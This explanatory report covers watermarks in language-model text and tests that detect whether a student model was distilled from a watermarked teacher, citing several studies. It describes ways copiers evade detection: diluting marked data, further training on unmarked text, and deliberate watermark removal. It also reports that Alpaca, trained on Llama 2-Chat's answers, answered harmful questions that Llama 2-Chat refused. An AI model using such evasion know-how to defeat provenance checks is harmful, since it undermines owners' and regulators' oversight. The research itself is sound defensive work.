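An owner who has not embedded a watermark can still look for a fingerprint, a peculiarity of the network that a copy would share. Charette and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum in 2019, that searches for adversarial images that cause the same mistake in the teacher and its students. Charette and colleagues consider it effective against students of a single teacher, but expect the averaged answers of an ensemble to weaken it. They do not distinguish between student architectures in either case. A student with different layers is likely to share fewer of the teacher's mistakes, because it often imitates the teacher less faithfully. Adversarial images also fool some networks unrelated to the teacher. To show that a fingerprint works across architectures, researchers would have to find that students share clearly more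 of the teacher's mistakes than independently trained networks with the students' architecture do.

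## Do watermarks in generated text reach a student from another model family?

The owner of a language model can put a watermark in the text the model generates. Every answer then carries some of the mark, so a student that trains on the answers also trains on the mark, as TwinMark's students did with its shifted logits. Using a different architecture for the student doesn't avoid this, because the text is the same whatever network learns from it. But the mark in any one sentence is faint, so the owner has to show that enough of it reached the student.

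### Choosing words with a secret key

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, then normally picks one of the likely ones at random. A keyed watermark makes this choice depend on a secret key and the last few tokens, called the window. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would both fit next.

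KGW, a scheme from 2023, hashes the key and the window to select a "green list", a fraction γ of all tokens. The model then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. Suppose δ is 2 and the only plausible next words, "grey" and "overcast", are equally likely. If only "grey" is green, its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%. After "wet and", the list is different and may include "overcast" but not "grey", so a reader notices no general preference for either word.

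To test a text, the owner recomputes the green list at every position and counts the green tokens. With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6. A text with 80 green tokens is almost five standard deviations above that average.

Other schemes leave the probabilities alone and change only where the randomness comes from. In one that Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, the key and the window give each token i a number rᵢ between 0 and 1, and the model picks the token with the largest value of

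rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the token's probability. If "overcast" and "grey" both have probability 0.5 and their numbers are 0.9 and 0.6, the values are 0.81 and 0.36, so the model writes "overcast". A word with probability 0.001 wins only if its number is extremely close to 1. The owner later checks whether the tokens in a text have unusually high numbers. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text has a similar aim. It draws candidates from the model's own probabilities and uses the key to decide a knockout tournament between them.

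### What training on marked text leaves behind

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested whether watermarks pass to a student. They had the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat write 100,000 instructions and answers with a KGW watermark, then fine-tuned the older Llama-1 on them. They call the detectable trace radioactivity, a term from earlier work on images.

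The trace is hard to detect with the ordinary test because green lists for different windows are unrelated. A student that has learned to prefer "grey" after "cold and" has learned nothing about what follows "wet and", so it can show the mark only after windows that appeared in its training data. Sander and colleagues therefore score hundreds of thousands of tokens and count only windows that occur in the teacher's marked text. An owner who has the suspect model's weights can run a stronger test by feeding marked text through the model and checking which token it rates most likely at each position.

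The table shows how little watermarked text is enough for detection. The p-value is the probability that a model never exposed to the watermark would score at least as high by chance.

| Text the owner holds | With the suspect's weights | With only the suspect's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The marked text the copier trained on | 1% marked, p below 10⁻³⁰ | 1% marked, p below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Other marked text from the same teacher | 5% marked, p below 10⁻⁵ | 10% marked, p below 10⁻⁵ |

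The second row is more realistic, because a copier can hide behind many accounts.

These tests can also produce false alarms. The owner prompts the suspect with marked text, and any model tends to repeat phrases from its prompt. When Sander and colleagues did not correct for this, the average p-value for models that had never trained on marked text was below 10⁻³⁰. After they counted each combination of window and token only once and left out windows from the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

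Sander and colleagues chose Llama-1 and Llama-2 because they were trained on different data. But the two models are successive generations of one family, with much the same layers, and they split text into the same tokens. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether watermarks reach students from another family.

### A student with different tokens

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) provide a better comparison in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. They had Llama 2 write 640,000 watermarked passages and trained two students on them. One student was another copy of Llama 2, and the other was Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model from a different family that uses different tokens. The table gives the median p-value for passages of 200 tokens. For text without a watermark, the median would be about 0.5.

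| Scheme and window | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Pythia student |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, one fixed green list | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| KGW, one token | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KGW, two tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Aaronson, two tokens | 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Aaronson, three tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Aaronson, four tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 | 0.3 |

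The change of family made little difference because Pythia learned from text, and the owner can split Pythia's answers into Llama's tokens before testing them. The length of the window mattered far more. Llama's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about a billion possible windows of two tokens and 33 trillion of three, and a student sees most of them rarely or never.

The mark may still be present when the p-value is 0.1, and a longer text could reveal it because weak evidence accumulates. Training the student on more text also makes the mark easier to detect. When Gu and colleagues trained a Llama student five times as long on the two-token KGW mark, using the teacher's probabilities, the median p-value fell from 0.1 to 0.012.

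Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found the same decline between model families, using a GLM-4 teacher and a Llama student. With a one-token window, they found overwhelming evidence of both KGW and SynthID-Text in a million tokens. With a two-token window they could still detect KGW but not SynthID-Text, and with a three-token window they could detect neither.

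If a student learns its teacher's watermark, finding the mark in a single text doesn't prove that the teacher wrote it. Gu and colleagues trained Alpaca, a model with weaker safeguards, on watermarked answers from Llama 2-Chat. Alpaca then answered 71% of a set of harmful questions, all of which Llama 2-Chat refused, and the harmful answers carried Llama 2-Chat's watermark with a median p-value of 0.002.

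### Comparing gradients instead of words

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, looked for a test that does not depend on exact windows recurring. In their threat model, a copier who does not know about the watermark sends prompts to the watermarked teacher and fine-tunes an existing language model on the answers. The copier may later train the student on unmarked data.

The owner can read only the suspect's answers and has no record of the copier's prompts. They pick one skill that the suspect may have copied, such as mathematics, and use only prompts of that kind. The test also requires running the teacher under the real key k* and under M decoy keys never used for customers. The test has four steps.

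1. Turn each text into a gradient. A small unmarked language model serves as a probe. For an answer y to a prompt x, the owner computes

   g(x, y) = ∇_θ log p_θ(y | x)

   which is the change in the probe's weights θ that would most quickly make the answer more likely. In practice, θ covers only a small trainable add-on to the probe. The average over the suspect's answers is Δ_sus, and the average over the teacher's answers under key k is Δ_k.

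2. Remove what all models have in common. Most of each gradient reflects the task, the format of the answers and ordinary language. The owner collects answers from 43 public models, finds the 100 directions in which their gradients vary most, and puts these into the columns of a matrix U. Subtracting the part of each gradient that lies along them leaves

   Δ̃ = (I − UUᵀ)Δ

3. Measure how closely the suspect's remainder points in the same direction as each key's:

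   S(k) = cos(Δ̃_sus, Δ̃_k)

4. Rank the real key among the decoys:

   p = (1 + number of decoys kⱼ with S(kⱼ) ≥ S(k*)) / (M + 1)

A simplified example shows why the second step matters. Suppose gradients have two coordinates, one for the task and one for the key. The suspect's gradient and the real key's are both (10, 1), and a decoy's is (10, −1). The suspect's cosine is 1 with the real key and 0.98 with the decoy, so both keys seem to match. Without the task coordinate, the cosines are 1 and −1, so only the real key matches.

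Chang and colleagues use 999 decoys. If the real key scores highest, p is 1/1,000, and if four decoys score at least as high as the real key, p is 5/1,000. A suspect that never learned from the teacher has no connection to any of the keys, so the real key is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. The owner doesn't need a theory of how S behaves, and the same procedure works for any keyed watermark.

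The guarantee is an average over possible keys, as it was for TwinMark, so an unlucky key can still flag too much unmarked text. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the typical key flagged 4.3% of the unmarked test cases, but the worst of the 1,000 keys flagged about a quarter. If the keys differed only through sampling noise, the worst would usually flag less than 13.5% in a test of this size.

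Preparing the references takes about 450 GPU-hours, mostly because the teacher has to generate 512 answers under each key. Testing a suspect model then takes about 1.6 GPU-hours. An outsider can't run the test without the owner's cooperation.

The "basin" in the title comes from an experiment with full access to a student's weights. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model once on marked answers and once on unmarked answers from the same teacher. They treated the weight change from the unmarked answers as the task direction and removed the part of the marked change that lay along it. A small step in the remaining direction made the mark undetectable, but a much larger step in the task direction did not. They infer that later training, which mostly changes how a student performs tasks, should leave the mark in place. However, the experiment used only one student and one key,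 and the remaining direction may reflect more than the watermark, since the two sets of answers also differ in wording by chance.

### How many students the test catches

For the main experiment, Chang and colleagues distilled a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights into 24 existing language models from what they count as six families. The students had between 135 million and 8.2 billion weights. For each window length, they trained 50 students from each model, or 1,200 in total, on 1,900 watermarked solutions to mathematics problems. The watermark was TextSeal, a variant of Aaronson's scheme that switches between two keys. The table shows the share of students flagged at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, alongside the results of Sander and colleagues' test on the same answers.

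| Window | New test | Earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 79% | 29% |
| Two tokens | 66% | 12% |
| Three tokens | 45% | 1.3% |

The figures for the earlier test are somewhat inconsistent. Its results for the 24 kinds of student average 17%, 7.5% and 0.4%, well below the pooled figures in the table. Chang and colleagues changed how they ran this test during the project, so the two sets of figures may come from different versions of it. The new test performs far better than either set.

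Detection also worked with other teachers, using Qwen2.5-3B as the student and a three-token window. With a Llama teacher, the test flagged every student at the 0.1% level, compared with 88% for the DeepSeek teacher, which is built on a Qwen model. With gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, it flagged only 30%. The students of the Llama and OpenAI teachers trained for eight passes through the data, versus three for the DeepSeek teacher's students, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but a teacher from another family clearly doesn't prevent detection.

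The test, again with a three-token window, flagged all students whose teacher used Aaronson's original scheme, 78% of those whose teacher used SynthID-Text, and 34% of those whose teacher used KGW. The SynthID-Text rate is much higher than one would expect from Pan and colleagues' word counts, which showed no signal at two tokens.

### Does the task or the architecture decide?

Chang and colleagues conclude that detection depends on whether the student learned the task rather than on its architecture. If so, someone copying a model could escape detection only by ending up with a poor copy. Grouping their results by family shows why this is plausible but hard to prove. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for students trained with the three-token window.

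| Students | Kinds | Mean accuracy | Flagged, one-token window | Flagged, three-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, including two DeepSeek versions | 15 | 73.3% | 97.2% | 59.3% |
| Llama | 4 | 48.0% | 88.5% | 44.5% |
| SmolLM2 | 3 | 7.0% | 21.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemma | 2 | 3.9% | 4.5% | 2.0% |

Results vary widely between families, but so does accuracy. Across the 24 kinds of student, the correlation between accuracy and the share flagged in the hardest setting is 0.90. Students from different families with similar accuracy often have similar results. For example, the test flags 66% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct students, which have 84% accuracy, and 70% of Qwen3-1.7B students, which have 82% accuracy.

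Qwen3-8B-Base is an exception to the pattern. Its students solve 87% of the problems, but in the hardest setting the test flags only 24% of these students, while a linear fit to all the results would predict about 72%. So a copier does not have to give up the skill to avoid detection.

This isn't evidence that architecture matters, because Qwen3-8B-Instruct has the same layers as the base version, yet its students score 90% and the test flags 92% of them. The two models differ in their starting weights, since the Instruct version was trained further to follow instructions. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because for Qwen2.5-1.5B the test flags 38% of the students that started from the base version and 34% of those that started from the Instruct version.

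Part of the problem may be that a student's accuracy after distillation includes what it could do before learning from this teacher. A model that already solves most of the test problems could score 87% while learning little from 1,900 solutions. Accuracy before distillation would help settle this, but Chang and colleagues report it only for their default student, Qwen2.5-3B, which rose from 48.5% to about 69%.

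Some students also inherited the watermark without learning the task. Gemma-2-2B solved only 11% of the problems with the one-token window. The new test, which uses gradients, flagged 7% of its students, while the earlier test flagged 88% of them from the same answers.

Chang and colleagues describe their students as 24 architectures, which overstates the variety. Several are versions of the same network, and counting by family and size gives 14. All of them belong to well-known transformer families, though Chang and colleagues don't mention this. The students were also existing language models, fine-tuned through small add-ons, rather than networks trained from random weights.

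The results therefore support a narrower claim, that the choice of transformer matters less than how well the student learns. A student with state-space or linear-attention layers would probably inherit the mark too, since it would train on the same marked text, but none of these studies tried one. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one of the converted models described earlier and its transformer source on the same marked answers, then comparing the two, since they differ in little besides their attention layers.

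### Where detection fails

The new test works only if the student learned mostly from marked text. With a three-token window and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it did no better than chance when at most 10% of the solutions carried the mark, and flagged more than 90% of students once three quarters did. A copier who combines answers from several companies could therefore keep each company's share too small for that company to detect. The same limit makes accidental exposure a less likely explanation for a positive result, because marked text picked up from the web, or from hired annotators who used a chatbot, would rarely make up most of a model's training text for a skill.

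The share flagged also rose with the size of the add-on, from 16% with the smallest that Chang and colleagues tried to 100% with one 32 times as large. The capacity argument predicts this for a faint mark.

Another weakness is that the owner has to guess which skill the copier wanted. Chang and colleagues tested 100 students, all trained on OpenR1-Math, with prompts from five sources. The table shows the share of students flagged at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

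| Prompts used in the test | New test, one-token window | New test, three-token window | Earlier test, one-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | 100% | 83% | 49% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 74% | 38% | 49% |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 14% | 10% | 13% |
| Programming | 5% | 4% | 19% |
| General conversation | 1% | 1% | 4% |

Even switching to easier mathematics made most students undetectable. The earlier test did better on programming, so an owner who is unsure of the copier's purpose has reason to run both tests, with a stricter threshold to account for running more than one.

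Later training on unmarked data is probably the most serious weakness, because a company might do it anyway to improve its product. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned students further on 1,900 unmarked solutions to programming and science problems. With the one-token window, the test had detected every student before this training, but afterward it flagged only 3%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The students' accuracy on GSM8K rose by almost five points. Training on unmarked multilingual mathematics left 33% of students detectable and raised accuracy by seven points. Every student remained detectable at the same level after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and changed the weights much less, and after the weights were rounded to eight bits.

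Earlier work also found that further training can weaken or remove a learned watermark. In one test by Sander and colleagues with access to the weights, a second round of fine-tuning on human text weakened the evidence of the watermark, raising the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still convincing. Gu and colleagues found that further training on ordinary text removed the learned watermark from short passages.

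Chang and colleagues argue that the watermark remains in the student's weights even when its answers no longer show it. A test with access to the weights still flagged 92% of the students trained on programming and science, at the same 5% level. But they ran it on the copier's own training text, which an owner would rarely have, and they acknowledge in an appendix that the result shows only that the students have memorized this text. On other prompts, the test's detection rate fell by 41 to 87 points.

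Pan and colleagues showed that copiers can also deliberately remove text watermarks that a student model has inherited, in one case with little loss of knowledge.

### Text watermarks in use

Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, the three laboratories it accused in February 2026. It traced them through internet addresses, request data and the timing of the traffic. The September advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and described how the companies spread their queries over several providers and resellers to avoid such tracing. Unlike these tracing methods, a watermark does not depend on knowing who requested the text.

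Chinese officials have both rejected the charge and defended the practice, as the Ministry of Commerce did in the reply described earlier. When the White House made a similar claim earlier in the year, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. A watermark could help determine whether a student learned from a particular teacher, but not whether the student's maker was entitled to train it that way.

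Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text. The watermarked models currently listed in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* include its newest, such as Claude Fable 5.2, and many older ones. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, and Anthropic's stated reason for using it is compliance with the EU AI Act, not detection of copies. Regulators, researchers and some other organisations can apply to use the detector. The detector checks pieces of text, so finding a distilled student would require a further test like those above.

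The exchanges in the February report were collected before the watermark was in place, so they can't carry it. How well the watermark would now pass to a student depends heavily on the length of the window, which Anthropic describes only as "a few words". If that means more than three tokens, the window would be longer than any that Chang and colleagues tested.

The campaigns also concentrated on programming, tool use and reasoning. Anthropic explains that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text because there is often only one correct next token, so the key can't affect the choice. Chang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made the teacher's output more predictable by lowering its temperature from 1 to 0.5. With a three-token window and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of students flagged fell from 99% to 51%. They trained all their students on mathematics,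 so it is still unclear how much of the watermark a student would inherit from code.
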